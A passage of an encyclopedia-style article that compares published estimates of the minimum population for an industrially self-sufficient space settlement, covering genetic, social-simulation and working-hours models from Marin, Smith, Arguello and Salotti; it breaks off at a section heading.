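# Estimates of the minimum population for an industrially self-sufficient space settlement

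## What self-sufficiency requires of a settlement

The minimum population for an industrially self-sufficient space settlement is the smallest number of people who could live beyond Earth indefinitely without supplies from it. They would have to grow their food, make their air, and replace every machine used to do so, as well as the machines that make those machines. Engineers, anthropologists and at least one novelist have estimated this number, mostly for Mars and sometimes for starships on voyages longer than a human lifetime. The highest estimate is tens of millions of times the lowest, and some engineers think automation could bring the number close to zero. More recently, writers on AI risk have asked a version of the same question, which is how many people an industry directed by AI systems would still need if it could not trade with anyone outside it.

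Much of the spread in the estimates comes from measuring different things. Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling*, simulated the social strains of a small mining colony that receives food from Earth. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, looked for a crew that could stay genetically healthy on a 6,300-year voyage, and also tested a far larger crew taken from a 2014 paper by the anthropologist Cameron Smith. *World ships* (2020) deals with the same problem and gives a figure between those two crew sizes. A calculation published in 2020 compares the hours that settlers on Mars could work with the hours that survival would take. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to carry people to Mars, gave a threshold for a city there in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017). The novelist Charles Stross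 asked how many people it takes to keep present technology going on Earth in his blog post *Insufficient Data* (2010), which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*.

| Figure | Author and year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Arguello and colleagues, 2023 | Smallest starting group that stayed above 10 people for 28 simulated years, with food from Earth |
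| 98 | Marin and Beluffi, 2018 | Smallest starship crew that came through every simulated 6,300-year voyage |
| 110 | Working-time calculation, 2020 | Settlers on Mars whose working hours just cover what survival takes |
| About 1,000 | *World ships*, 2020 | Starship crew with a safety margin over the low hundreds that genetics might allow |
| 14,000 | Cameron Smith, 2014, as cited by Marin and Beluffi | Starship crew large enough to stay genetically healthy over several generations |
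| 1 million | Musk, 2017 | Threshold for a self-sustaining city on Mars |
| 100 million to 1 billion | Charles Stross, 2010, as quoted by Marginal Revolution | People needed to maintain present technology, though not necessarily to extend it |

### Autarky and the renewal condition

Doing without imports is usually called autarky. In *How to Industrialize Mars*, a 2018 talk to the Mars Society, Casey Handmer defined it as the capacity for indefinite isolated survival. Handmer, a physicist then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was speaking in a private capacity. A settlement with this capacity can still trade, and Handmer expects Mars and Earth to go on exchanging essential parts in all but the worst circumstances. Until a settlement reaches autarky, it has a grace period, which is how long its people could last if the ships stopped coming. Handmer's book *How To Industrialize Mars* (2018),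 on which the talk was based, puts that period at about a year for the International Space Station and Antarctic bases, and at perhaps five years for some nuclear submarines.

A settlement needs to know how to make things and to make them fast enough. Handmer's example is Cody Reeder, who makes videos about mining, farming and purifying chemicals from scratch. A thousand people with Reeder's abilities could probably make anything on a Mars base, but they could not make everything on it as fast as it broke. Handmer points out that it is sometimes hard to keep the tractors and trucks running even on Reeder's own ranch in Utah, which has breathable air and a parts supplier that delivers. A list of what the settlers can make is therefore not very informative unless it includes how fast they can make each item.

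Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, writes the requirement as an equation, to be applied separately to each class of equipment:

*dK/dt = P − δK*

*K* is the stock of working equipment, *P* is the amount of new equipment that enters service each year, and *δ* (delta) is the fraction of the stock that retires for good each year, after repairs. The left-hand side is the rate at which the stock grows or shrinks. For the stock to hold steady, *P* must be at least *δK*. In a settlement cut off from Earth, new equipment can come only from local workshops or stored spares. Spares run out, so the renewal condition is that the workshops must eventually produce at least *δK* each year.

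Suppose, using invented numbers, that a settlement needs 1,000 pumps and a pump lasts ten years on average. Then *δ* is 0.1, and the workshops must make 100 pumps a year to maintain the stock. If they make only 60, the settlement loses 40 pumps in the first year and fewer each year after that, because a smaller stock has fewer pumps to wear out. The stock levels off at 600, the number that 60 replacements a year can sustain. Whether the settlers survive then depends on whether 600 pumps are enough. Turyshev's calculations similarly show that when output is too low for the target, the stock levels off below it however long building continues.

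This example is optimistic because it holds output at 60 a year, although the workshops' own machines also wear out. If output falls in proportion to the stock, the stock shrinks by about 4 per cent a year, halving roughly every 17 years, and never levels off. The equation also spreads failures out over time, but equipment delivered by one fleet tends to wear out at about the same time. Workshops sized for 100 pumps a year would therefore have to start stockpiling well before the original thousand began to fail.

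A large store of spares can delay a shortage but not prevent it. Turyshev calculates the delay as the usable stock divided by the yearly deficit. The settlement that needs 100 pumps a year and makes 60 is short by 40, so 400 spares last ten years and 800 last twenty. To avoid running out eventually, it must raise output to 100 a year. The deadline may come sooner than the average stock suggests, because the settlement is in trouble when the first indispensable item runs out. If it has fifty years' worth of bolts but only three years' worth of airlock seals, it has three years to start making seals.

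The proper use of stores is to cover interruptions. Turyshev gives the example of a wastewater plant that fails for ten days in every 35. Tanks can hold the water during each failure, but the plant then has only 25 days to treat 35 days' worth. Its capacity must be at least 1.4 times the normal flow, or the tanks will eventually overflow. A settlement therefore needs some productive capacity beyond its average consumption, and people or machines to run it.

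### Why 99 per cent closure can still fail

Closure is the share of a production system's needs, measured by mass or by number of parts, that the system makes for itself. Handmer ranks the steps towards full closure on Mars roughly in this order: oxygen; water and fuel; plastics and some food; masonry; structural metals; and then alloys, electronics, advanced chemistry and computer processors. The later products weigh very little but are much harder to make than the heavy early ones, so a settlement could reach 99 per cent closure by mass without being able to make computer chips.

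In another invented case, a settlement uses up 1,000 tonnes of equipment a year and makes 990 tonnes of it. The missing ten tonnes are a trivial amount to ship, but if they include the controllers for the pumps and the bearings for the motors, the pumps and motors will fail one after another once shipments stop. The 990 tonnes of locally made tanks, pipes and girders cannot replace them. Turyshev's equation therefore has to hold for each class of equipment separately, so that surplus structural material does not make up for a missing sensor or catalyst.

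A settlement that makes a high share of its goods, whether measured by tonnes or by kinds of part, can still depend heavily on imports. If each machine contains 200 kinds of part and the settlers can make 99 per cent of all kinds, with the missing kinds scattered at random, only about 13 per cent of the machines would contain no imported parts.

A settlement may also need imports to make its own finished goods. Turyshev describes a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes a year of one family of products, enough to meet all demand for them. The plant still takes in 16.1 tonnes a year from Earth. About ten tonnes are process inputs, and the rest supports the plant itself, including replacement parts for its power system. Making the products locally cuts continuing imports by 84 per cent, which saves freight costs, but the plant would still stop if deliveries from Earth ended.

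A settlement could sometimes survive without the last 1 per cent. Some imports are luxuries, and settlers might replace others with cruder parts of their own. But cruder parts will often be heavier or wear out sooner, which raises *δ* and therefore the work of upkeep. So a closure percentage means little without a list of what is missing and some idea of how the settlers would cope without it.

### People, hours and skills

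Even with the right equipment, a settlement needs enough people to reproduce safely, enough hours of labour and enough distinct skills. Each requirement sets a minimum population, and the settlement must meet the highest of the three. Published estimates often cover only one requirement.

The genetic minimum is the smallest founding group likely to avoid extinction through inbreeding, infertility and chance deaths. Marin and Beluffi's simulation tracks ages, fertility, kinship and accidents, and includes one disaster that strikes 30 per cent of the crew. Its 98 people might well avoid inbreeding for six thousand years, but the simulation leaves out the work of repairing the ship, so the result is not evidence that 98 people could keep the air breathable.

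A working-time budget compares the hours a population can work with the hours its survival requires. More settlers can do more work but also need more done for them, so a larger population helps mainly through sharing. One air plant, for example, can serve a hundred people with little more labour than it takes to serve ten. Specialists also work faster than people who do everything. Handmer's thousand Cody Reeders know enough, but there are too few of them to do all the work in time.

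The list of skills a settlement needs hardly shrinks as its population does. A settlement of fifty people needs someone who can treat an abscess and someone who can rewind a motor, just as a settlement of five thousand does. Specialists also retire and have to be replaced. Stross observed that a field with only 500 specialists still has to train about 20 new ones a year, plus future trainers and an allowance for people who drop out. This is the renewal condition applied to people, with *K* at 500 and a working life of 25 years. In a very small settlement, each adult would have to cover several specialities, and one accident could remove the only person who understood the reactor.

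A remedy for one shortage may do nothing for another. Machinery saves working hours but does not widen the gene pool, and it can lengthen the list of skills a settlement needs, since somebody has to be able to fix it. In the table, 98 is based on kinship and 110 on working time, so their closeness is a coincidence rather than agreement between two methods. Arguello and colleagues' figure of 22 describes a group that held together under stress between food deliveries, so it does not set a minimum for genetic diversity, skills or working time.

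### Survival, present technology and growth

The estimates also differ in how much technology the settlers are supposed to keep. The least demanding goal is bare survival, which Handmer notes a single naked person could manage in some places on Earth. On Mars, people would need pressurised buildings, a power supply and a good deal of chemistry just to breathe. How much industry they need beyond that is disputed. The estimate of 110 people assumes a group living under one dome, growing food in glass greenhouses and managing without computers or robots. Handmer requires a self-sufficient city to make its own computers and rockets, and concludes that it would need more than a million people.

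Stross's goal was to keep the whole of present technology, including much that Mars settlers might never miss. One example is civil aviation, whose specialities alone Stross thought might take half a million people. The estimates of 100 million and 110 are therefore answers to different questions, and someone could accept both. Most of the disagreement between the low and high estimates is about which present technologies survival on Mars depends on, directly or several steps back in the supply chain.

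A growing settlement must make additional equipment as well as replace what is retired. Turyshev adds the growth rate *γ* (gamma) to the retirement rate *δ*, so yearly output must be at least (*δ* + *γ*)*K*. For the 1,000 pumps, growth of 1 per cent a year raises the requirement from 100 to 110. Growth adds proportionally more to the required output when equipment lasts longer. In Turyshev's case of 1,000 residents, where equipment lasts about twenty years on average, the same 1 per cent adds a fifth. Handmer's plan has the population doubling every 26 months, with most of the help coming from Earth. If Earth sent no pumps, the workshops would need to make about 420 a year at first.

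A settlement could therefore sustain itself at a fixed size but be unable to expand. It would still be precarious, because rebuilding after a fire or an epidemic, like expanding, requires more capacity than replacing what wears out in an ordinary year.

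## Population floors set by reproduction and accidents

Some of the smallest estimates are of how few people could keep having healthy children without newcomers. In a small closed group, everyone eventually has to marry a relative, and a run of ordinary bad luck can wipe out the group before then. A genetic minimum therefore depends on how much risk its author accepts and over how many generations.

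### Calculating a genetic minimum

Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, *F*, which is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in one ancestor. Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, calculates it from the family tree. Each ancestor the parents share adds (½)^(*P* + *M* + 1) to *F*, where *P* is the number of generations from the father back to that ancestor and *M* is the number from the mother. First cousins share two grandparents, each two generations back, so their child's *F* is 2 × (½)^5, or 6.25 per cent. For the child of a brother and sister it is 25 per cent. Marin treats harm as beginning to show at 5 per cent and becoming serious at 10 per cent.

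A group that forbids cousins to marry still becomes more inbred over time. Chance decides which founders' genes reach the next generation, and whenever a line of genes dies out the survivors are a little more alike. This is genetic drift. Turyshev gives the standard formula for it:

*F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))^G*

*G* is the number of generations and *Nₑ* is the effective population, the number of breeders in an idealised group with the same rate of genetic drift. *Nₑ* is usually well below the headcount, because some people have no children and others have many. An uneven sex ratio lowers it further. A group of 10 fathers and 90 mothers drifts as fast as one of 18 fathers and 18 mothers. Over 40 generations, keeping *F* below 5 per cent takes about 390 effective breeders, and keeping it below 1 per cent takes about 1,990. Turyshev does not regard either limit as a safety threshold, and concludes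 that no universal founding number exists.

Chance also affects births and deaths directly, especially in a very small group. If a settlement has ten children of about the same age, the probability that at least eight are the same sex is about one in nine. With a hundred children, the probability that at least 80 are the same sex is about one in a billion.

Mothers must also have more than two children each on average, to make up for girls who die young and women who have none. Turyshev puts the required average at 2.34 if 95 per cent of girls reach reproductive age and 90 per cent of those women have children. A temporary fall in births can also reduce births a generation later. In Turyshev's example of 1,000 people, five years with a quarter fewer births reduce the population by only 1.7 per cent at first. Twenty years later, a quarter fewer people are reaching the age of 20, and they have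 fewer children in total even though fertility has recovered.

### Moore's 160 and Smith's 40,000

John Moore, an anthropologist at the University of Florida, based his estimate of the crew needed for a 200-year space voyage on whether people could find spouses. He used Ethnopop, a program he had written to simulate small migrating bands of early humans. The University of Florida's *Distant space travel better conducted as family affair* (2002) reports his result as a starting crew of 150 to 180, which would give everyone at least ten possible spouses within three years of their own age. Moore published the result in a book chapter the following year.

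*New Scientist*'s report on the work, preserved in the mailing-list post *160 for Space Migration* (2002), gives the minimum as 160, or 80 if women wait until they are 35 to 40 to have children. Later births lengthen each generation, so fewer generations fit into 200 years. Moore had not yet considered the medical risks of late births, and the lower figure depends on the crew's descendants also delaying having children.

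Moore's figure does not account for catastrophes. Ethnopop could simulate epidemics and disasters, but Marin notes that nobody used those features for a spaceflight. The figure is also for a voyage that ends, whereas an isolated settlement would have no other people to rejoin. Dennis O'Rourke of the University of Utah, who looked at the genetics of the same journey, told *New Scientist* that the loss of variation would be quite small and would not matter much if the travellers rejoined other people afterwards.

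In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, Smith (2014) found that a voyage of about 150 years, or five generations, would need 14,000 to 44,000 people. He recommended 40,000, of whom 23,400 would be of reproductive age. The higher number is not due to a longer journey. Inbreeding alone does not explain it either, since by the drift formula about 250 effective breeders would hold *F* to 1 per cent over five generations.

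Smith wanted to keep nearly all of the founders' genetic variety and to have plenty of people left after a disaster. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) describes simulations in which a crew of 150 lost 80 per cent of its diversity over 30 generations, while a crew of 40,000 lost none. The drift formula predicts a loss of only about 10 per cent for 150 effective breeders, so the simulations were presumably measuring something more easily lost, such as rare gene variants. Whether a settlement needs all of those variants to stay healthy is a separate question. *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*, by Mike Wall for Space.com, reports that Smith also cited evidence from wildlife, telling a NASA working group that almost no natural vertebrate populations fall below about 5,000 to 7,000, and that many that do later die out.

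The recommended population of 40,000 includes a large safety margin. *Interstellar Migration Ship Population* (2013), a draft on Smith's blog, presents it as a rough average of estimates from 18,000 to 60,000. In a comment at Centauri Dreams, Smith instead described it as about twice an ideal figure of 18,000, comparing the extra to the safety margins in aircraft engineering. Smith also gave about 10,000 there as a more realistic genetic minimum than 150.

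Marin's program, also called HERITAGE, simulated both crews on a 200-year voyage, with a disaster killing 30 per cent of them in year 75. The crew of 150 survived, although Smith had thought a crew that size would always be on the verge of extinction in a large catastrophe. By the end it had about 56 people, a fifth of them inbred to some degree. Smith's 14,000 had fallen to about 6,200, of whom fewer than one in 400 were inbred. Both crews shrank mainly because of a fixed rule of about two children per woman, which is below replacement. When Marin extended the smaller crew's voyage to 500 years, it died out in about year 470.

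A larger crew reduced inbreeding but was not necessary for surviving the loss of 30 per cent. It could be necessary in a worse disaster. If 90 per cent died, a crew of 150 would be left with 15 people, while a crew of 14,000 would still have 1,400.

### How 98 people last 6,300 years

Marin and Beluffi replaced the fixed birth rule with one that responds to the number of people on board. Their simulated ship holds 500. Each year, if the crew is smaller than 450, the program lets women have three children on average. At 450 it stops new conceptions until deaths bring the number back down. People may have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and they have no permanent partners. The program pairs them at random and rejects any match that would produce an inbred child.

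The random pairing is one reason the result is lower than Moore's, because changing partners spreads the founders' genes through more combinations than staying with one partner does. Marin and Beluffi also allow a longer period for having children than Moore did. They simulated 100 voyages for each crew size. About half of the crews of 50 arrived, as did 94 to 98 per cent of the crews of 68 and every crew of 98. A hundred successes in a hundred runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. A real crew would have to accept this control over who has children, with whom and when, for more than six thousand years.

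The ban on inbreeding raises the minimum crew. Crews of 60 reached their destination without trouble when the program allowed an *F* of up to 10 per cent, but three of ten sample voyages failed under a complete ban. The catastrophe has hardly any effect because it comes in year 2500, when any surviving crew has grown to nearly 450 and can easily replace its losses. Marin and Beluffi acknowledge that early or frequent disasters could be fatal, but they did not test this. A plague in year 20 would have been much more dangerous to a crew of 98.

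The program's ban on inbreeding must have covered only fairly close relatives, while more distant kinship built up. If nobody aboard ever had related parents, a person in the seventh generation born on the ship would need 128 different founders as ancestors, and there were only 98. As a rough illustration, 450 effective breeders over 175 generations of 36 years would reach an *F* of about 18 per cent by the drift formula, well past the level that Marin considers serious. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit and say that it might rise once the program includes drift, mutation and selection.

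### Where the figure of 22 comes from

Arguello and colleagues at George Mason University got the figure of 22 from an agent-based model, a program that gives each simulated person a set of traits and lets them interact. The settlers are split equally among four personality types: agreeable, social, reactive and neurotic. Each type starts with a different capacity to cope with stress, and settlers also vary in management and engineering skill. Every week they pair up for work, meet their neighbours and sometimes deal with an accident.

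The colony begins with its habitat already built, a nuclear generator and about three years' worth of supplies. Every 78 weeks a ship from Earth normally brings more food and may bring four more settlers. Over the 28 simulated years, 18 visits could add as many as 72 people to the original 22. The team counted a colony as stable if it had at least ten people, but allowed it to fall below ten for up to a year and a half. They chose ten because the settlers had five jobs to cover (air, water, food, waste and emergencies) and each job needed two skills.

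The team ran the model five times for each starting size. Colonies that began with 22 people succeeded, but those that began with 10, 14, 18, 26 or 38 failed. Adding four people to a colony of 22 should not make it less stable, so five runs were probably too few to separate the effect of size from luck. Anamaria Berea, a member of the team, told Popular Science that the minimum was "somewhere between 10 and 50" (*To create a small Mars colony, leave the jerks on Earth*). Berea (2026) reports tens of thousands of runs for a later model of a lunar base.

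Berea told Popular Science that the Blue Marble institute, a non-profit research group, had asked the team to check earlier estimates of 100 to 300 people. She said she had suggested simulating human behaviour instead. Agreeable settlers were the only type to last through every run, and neurotic ones died fastest, partly because the program gives agreeable settlers the most coping capacity at the start and neurotic ones the least. The team chose not to model sex and reproduction.

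Jean-Marc Salotti, the astronautics researcher who produced the estimate of 110, objected in Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars* that 22 people could not build and sustain an autonomous colony. He thought they might survive for a while if somebody else provided the equipment and supplies, but that autonomy would take more people, with a wider range of skills and a larger gene pool. This seems right, and nothing in the model appears to count against it. The team's page for the program, the Computational Model Library's *An Agent-Based Model of Space Settlements*, presents a minimum "in the tens and not hundreds" as contradicting earlier work, although the 110 people in Salotti's estimate have to support themselves. When Universe Today asked Berea, in *What's the Bare Minimum Number of People for a Mars Habitat?*, how many people a fully self-sustaining colony would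 need, she doubted that such a colony could exist.

### Frozen embryos, immigrants and the need for labour

None of these numbers accounts for the people needed to run industry. Marin in effect assumes that the ship runs itself or needs only very simple human help. *World ships*, which Smith and Marin later wrote with two colleagues, treats genetic health, passing on knowledge and reliable equipment as separate requirements. On a ship of the size the paper discusses, several components would need repair or replacement every second. According to Space.com, Smith also argued that a self-sufficient Mars settlement would need many people to do the specialised jobs involved.

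A settlement could greatly lower its genetic minimum by taking frozen sperm, eggs or embryos. A child whose father is an unrelated donor has an *F* of zero, however closely related the adults in the settlement are. Marin thinks even a tiny crew could carry enough genetic material to prevent inbreeding entirely, and notes that using stored sperm is much simpler than in vitro fertilisation. Smith set the idea aside because it was so unlike the way human communities have lived.

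Unlike a starship, a Mars settlement could also gain new genes from later immigrants. David Warmflash applies Smith's figures to Mars in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Here's what potential Mars colonists really need from Earth*. He accepts that continuing waves of settlers would change the case, but he still wants a large and diverse group from the beginning. If the ships eventually stopped, everyone who had arrived by then would count towards the founding population, so the first landing would not have to meet the genetic minimum alone.

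Neither remedy reduces the amount of work. An embryo needs a woman to carry it and adults to raise the child, and Turyshev adds that somebody must maintain the equipment that preserves and uses the bank. Turyshev calculates that keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.87 people, if each works 1,800 hours a year. If a settlement of 98 had 50 working adults, ten such posts would take 49 of them, leaving one for all the farming, teaching and repairs. Ten thousand frozen embryos would add no workers for about two decades, and raising the first children would take adults away from those posts. Immigrants could start work at once, but they would need air, food and living space.

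## The case for about a hundred settlers

The estimate of 110 settlers comes from counting working hours. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked how many people a group on Mars would need to do all the work of survival if supplies from Earth stopped, perhaps because of a war or because a new government refused to keep paying. He took the simulated crew of 98 as evidence that a group of about this size could stay genetically healthy, and concentrated on engineering and labour.

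### How the model counts hours

Salotti divides the work into five domains. Ecosystem management covers air, water, farming and waste, and energy covers solar cells, electricity, heat and methane fuel. Industry includes mining and making metals, glass, chemicals and clothes. Building includes new construction and maintenance. Social activities include raising and teaching children, health care, cooking, meetings and some recreation.

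For each activity, Salotti estimates how many hours per Martian year (687 Earth days, or 16,487 hours) a person living alone and sharing nothing would have to spend on it. For equipment that lasts longer than a year, such as solar cells, which wear out after about fifteen years, the estimate includes a yearly share of the work of replacing it. A lone settler would need about 59,000 hours in total, more than three and a half times the number in a Martian year.

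Sharing reduces the hours of work needed per person. Salotti divides each person's time for a task by a sharing factor, *n^a*, where *n* is the number of settlers and *a* is an exponent between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0, sharing saves no time, and every new settler adds as much work as the first. If *a* is 1, the task takes the same total time however many people it serves.

He chooses most exponents by estimating the sharing factor for a group of 100. One oxygen plant can serve everybody in the same habitat, so he puts the factor for oxygen at 25, which makes *a* about 0.7. The work of building a habitat is harder to share. Ten specialists might work 20 times as fast as one person doing everything, which would halve the total labour. Halving it again might take more than 100 people, so *a* is about 0.3.

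The settlement can survive if the hours each person needs are fewer than the hours each person has:

*r₁/n^(a₁) + r₂/n^(a₂) + … < w*

Each *r* is the time one activity would take a lone settler, and *w* is the time the average settler has available. Since both sides are per person, *w* stays the same as the group grows, while the left-hand side falls. The minimum population is the size at which the two sides are equal.

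Salotti lists 31 activities, ten of which appear below. The last column applies the formula to 110 people.

| Activity | Hours a year for a lone settler | Exponent *a* | Hours a year per person among 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 940 | 0.3 | 229 |
| Air management | 380 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Solar-cell production | 1,880 | 0.6 | 112 |
| Metal production | 5,640 | 0.6 | 336 |
| Chemical industry | 5,640 | 0.6 | 336 |
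| Production of clothes | 1,880 | 0.6 | 112 |
| Construction of new buildings | 940 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Raising babies | 1,500 | 0.3 | 366 |
| Health care | 1,500 | 0.1 | 937 |
| Culture, sport and entertainment | 940 | 0 | 940 |

Industry takes about half of a lone settler's hours, but among 110 people social activities take about half, because a group can share a furnace much more easily than the care of a baby. Health care takes many hours partly because it includes brushing teeth, washing hands and cutting hair. Salotti sets aside time for hygiene elsewhere, so he may be counting some of these hours twice.

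The hours are informed guesses. Most are round numbers for an Earth year, multiplied by 1.88 to convert them to a Martian year, so 500, 1,000 and 3,000 hours become 940, 1,880 and 5,640. The exponents are no more certain. Salotti's worked example gives habitat building an exponent of 0.3, but his table uses 0.7 for constructing new buildings. Using 0.3 in the table would raise the minimum from 110 to about 120.

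### Checking the hours available

Salotti allows ten hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing, which leaves 14 hours, or 58.3 per cent of the time. He then deducts a quarter because young children do no work and older children and elderly people do less. That should give 43.75 per cent, or 7,213 hours per person in a Martian year. However, the paper takes three quarters of the 41.7 per cent spent sleeping, eating and washing, and gets 31.25 per cent, or 5,152 hours.

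The tables suggest that Salotti used the correct percentage when he calculated 110. For a group that size, the hours in the tables add up to about 6,780 per person, far more than the 5,152 supposedly available. With only 5,152 hours, the group would need about 250 people. If he had used the wrong percentage to calculate 110, correcting it would give the settlers 40 per cent more time and lower the minimum to about 56, in a simplified version of the model with a single exponent of 0.5.

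The remaining gap between 6,780 and 7,213 hours probably arises because Salotti's text reserves a twelfth of all time, or 1,374 hours, for culture, sport and entertainment, while the table allows only 940. With 1,374 hours in the sum, the two sides of the inequality meet at 110 people. The 31.25 per cent is therefore probably a slip in the write-up, and lowering 110 to 56 would correct the same error twice. The calculations below use 7,213 hours of available time and 1,374 hours of recreation.

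The fourteen hours a day include cooking, child care and recreation, so the schedule is less harsh than it sounds. Each working settler would spend about 49 hours a week on the four technical domains, with no holidays, and about as long on the social one.

### What the settlers do without

Salotti reduces the working hours needed by choosing simple technology. The air in the settlers' shared dome is 80 per cent oxygen, at about a third of Earth's sea-level pressure. The glass greenhouses have iron frames, and reflectors behind them supply extra sunlight. The settlers mix their own soil from rock, salts, water and organic waste, and clean their water with natural filters. They do without computers, robots, LED lamps and the complex chemistry needed to grow crops without soil.

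A few metres of soil over the dome would stop most of the radiation but also shut out the light. Salotti suggests that the settlers might choose thinner protection and transparent windows, even though this could shorten their life expectancy by three to five years.

Even so, the settlers must produce iron, glass, ceramics, a kind of concrete and simple vehicles. They must also make solar cells and spacesuits from local materials. Salotti acknowledges that both will be difficult to make without modern tools but assumes that the settlers can manage it, which is probably the most doubtful assumption in the model. Turyshev includes solar cells among the parts that a settlement would import at first, and describes making a power plant entirely locally as unproved.

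The assumption looks bolder when the hours are converted into jobs. If, say, a quarter of the 110 people do no work, about 82 are left. Split according to the technical hours in Salotti's tables, about 41 of them work in industry, 18 in ecosystem management, 14 in building and maintenance, and 10 in energy. The whole chemical industry has about eight workers. Two or three people make all the solar cells from silicon that others have extracted, and another two or three make all the clothes, apparently including the spacesuits.

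The tables allow even less time for air management, about 1,560 hours a year for the entire settlement, or a little over two hours a day. Having one person watch the air plant around the clock would take more than ten times as long. The plant would therefore have to run unattended for most of the day, without a computer to control it. That may be possible with simple valves, floats and alarms, but the model includes no design for such a plant.

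### How far the answer moves

An earlier conference paper, Salotti's *Minimum number of settlers for survival on another planet* (2019), uses a single exponent for all the work. The minimum population is then:

*n = (r/w)^(1/a)*

This version shows what happens if the work takes longer than expected. To halve the hours each person needs, the group must be four times as large if the exponent is 0.5 and about ten times as large if it is 0.3. The following figures, which are illustrative and not Salotti's own results, start from 110 people and increase all the work by the same proportion.

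| Amount of work | Minimum if *a* = 0.5 | Minimum if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| As Salotti estimates | 110 | 110 |
| Twice as much | 440 | About 1,100 |
| Ten times as much | 11,000 | About 237,000 |

Neither exponent matches the full model exactly. Between one settler and 110, the sharing factors in the 2020 tables give an average exponent of about 0.45. Near 110, the effective exponent is only about 0.34, because by then the group has made most of the easy savings and much of the remaining work is social.

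A less severe test increases only the technical work, because more difficult metallurgy would not add to the work of raising children. Doubling the technical work in the full tables raises the minimum to about 320, and increasing it tenfold raises the minimum to about 5,400.

Salotti gives ranges of error for the technical hours and exponents, which he describes as heuristic, but no resulting range for the population. With every technical estimate wrong by the full amount, the minimum would be about 23 people if all the errors were favourable and about 1,300 if all were unfavourable. Independent errors would largely cancel out and keep the result well inside those limits, but these errors may not be independent. For example, if Salotti has overestimated how fast people work with simple tools, he has probably done so in mining, metals, glass and chemicals.

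Salotti's 2019 conference paper reports a range from 100 people to 10,000, although its most optimistic inputs give about 350. It assumes that a lone settler would need between 100,000 and 400,000 hours of work per Earth year, whereas the 2020 tables add up to about 31,000. The time available to each settler is nearly the same in both papers, and sharing is on average slightly less effective in the later one, so the drop to 110 comes from the smaller estimate of the work. Salotti's move from six broad activities to 31 narrower ones may have improved that estimate, but neither paper checks its estimate against how long the work takes on Earth.

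Some work might be impossible to share. In the formula, an activity with an exponent of 0 takes the same time per person whatever the size of the group. Recreation is the only such activity in Salotti's list. If the unshareable work came to more than 7,213 hours per person, no population would be large enough, however efficiently people did everything else.

Sharing can also reach a limit. Salotti caps the factor for raising babies at 8, since one adult can watch only a limited number of toddlers. He also points out that a settlement divided into groups of a hundred, each with its own life support, would lose half the benefit of sharing that equipment when the 101st person arrived. The other factors in the model keep rising as the population grows. If they all stopped at their values for 100 people, each settler would need about 7,450 hours, some 240 more than are available, and adding people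 would never close the gap. The figure of 237,000 therefore shows how sensitive the model is, but it isn't useful as a prediction, because it relies on sharing that keeps improving far beyond the sizes Salotti had in mind.

### The argument for simple technology

The best reason to take a low number seriously is that a small settlement might save labour by doing without complex products, which need long supply chains. To make computers, it would need factories for miniature electronics, and other factories to supply and repair those. Computers and robots would make the settlers more productive, but Salotti argues that in a small group they would take more labour than they saved.

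Salotti (2019), in *Parametric equation for the settlement of mars*, supposes that providing one person with everything in a modern society would take a million hours of work a year without sharing. With an exponent of 0.54 and a working year of 2,000 hours, his formula gives a minimum of about 100,000 people for self-sufficiency. He then considers a "frugal" society with the technology of about 1950 to 1970, which included cars, rockets and spacesuits but few computers. He assumes that this halves the work, since the settlers need fewer factories and simpler objects last longer and are easier to repair. The minimum then falls to about 28,000.

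The halving is also an assumption, and the exponent affects the result at least as much. Salotti also tries exponents of 0.52 and 0.6 for the modern society, which give about 155,000 and 31,000 people. People in the 1950s built rockets without small computers, but they belonged to large industrial economies, so their example doesn't show that a small group could live this way.

In the same paper, Salotti finds that to survive, 100 people would need to cut the work by roughly another factor of ten and share nearly everything. He thinks this might be possible, but probably not with good living conditions. They would have very simple tools and would spend most of their time farming and extracting water, with little time left for industry or medicine. The 2020 model gives almost the same population for a rather different way of life, with half the technical work in industry and only about a fifth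 in food, air, water and waste.

Simplicity does save a lot of power and labour in some cases. In Turyshev's example of a settlement of 1,000, crop lamps use 6.7 of the 11.8 megawatts the site needs before any manufacturing. Growing food in sunlight would remove more than half of that demand, along with the work of making and replacing the equipment that supplies the power. Thinner radiation shielding would also save labour. Turyshev calculates that it would take about 63,000 tonnes of Martian soil to shield one hectare to a chosen dose limit.

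In other cases the simple method may not work. Soil that the Phoenix lander sampled contained about half a per cent perchlorate, a toxic salt. Turyshev cites experiments in which Martian-type soil stunted some crops and simple washing did not fully restore growth. If the settlers had to clean their soil chemically, or grow crops without soil, they would need some of the complex chemistry that Salotti leaves out. An atmosphere of 80 per cent oxygen would let them build lighter walls, but its fire risk would need testing.

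Salotti calls 110 a rough estimate and invites others to change his assumptions, which the model makes easy. A large mistake about a single activity can have a limited effect on the result. If making solar cells took twenty times as much work as he allows, the minimum would only double, to about 220. An error that affects all the industries together would change the estimate much more, as would leaving out an essential industry.

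He nevertheless told Live Science in 2023 that he stood by 110 as a minimum. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) notes that SpaceX hopes to send 100 people to Mars at a time and suggests that even the first group could be self-sufficient. Salotti's model does not support this, because it assumes that a working base already exists. He also thinks that the settlers should begin with large stocks of resources and spare parts, since an early accident could cripple production. He expects them to build up reserves, found new bases and add industries one by one, reaching a modern society only after centuries. At exactly 110 people, the only hours available for industries not on his list are those the budget sets aside for innovation and unforeseen events.

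The budget also treats all workers' hours as interchangeable. If ten of the 110 settlers died, each remaining worker would, under the formula, have to work about half an hour more a day, which they could easily take from recreation. That would not help if the ten included everyone who knew how to make solar cells. Salotti provides for education and training, but for 110 people the allowance totals only about 14 hours a day. In that time, teachers would have to educate all the children and train a successor for every trade, from medicine to glassmaking.

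## The case for about a million

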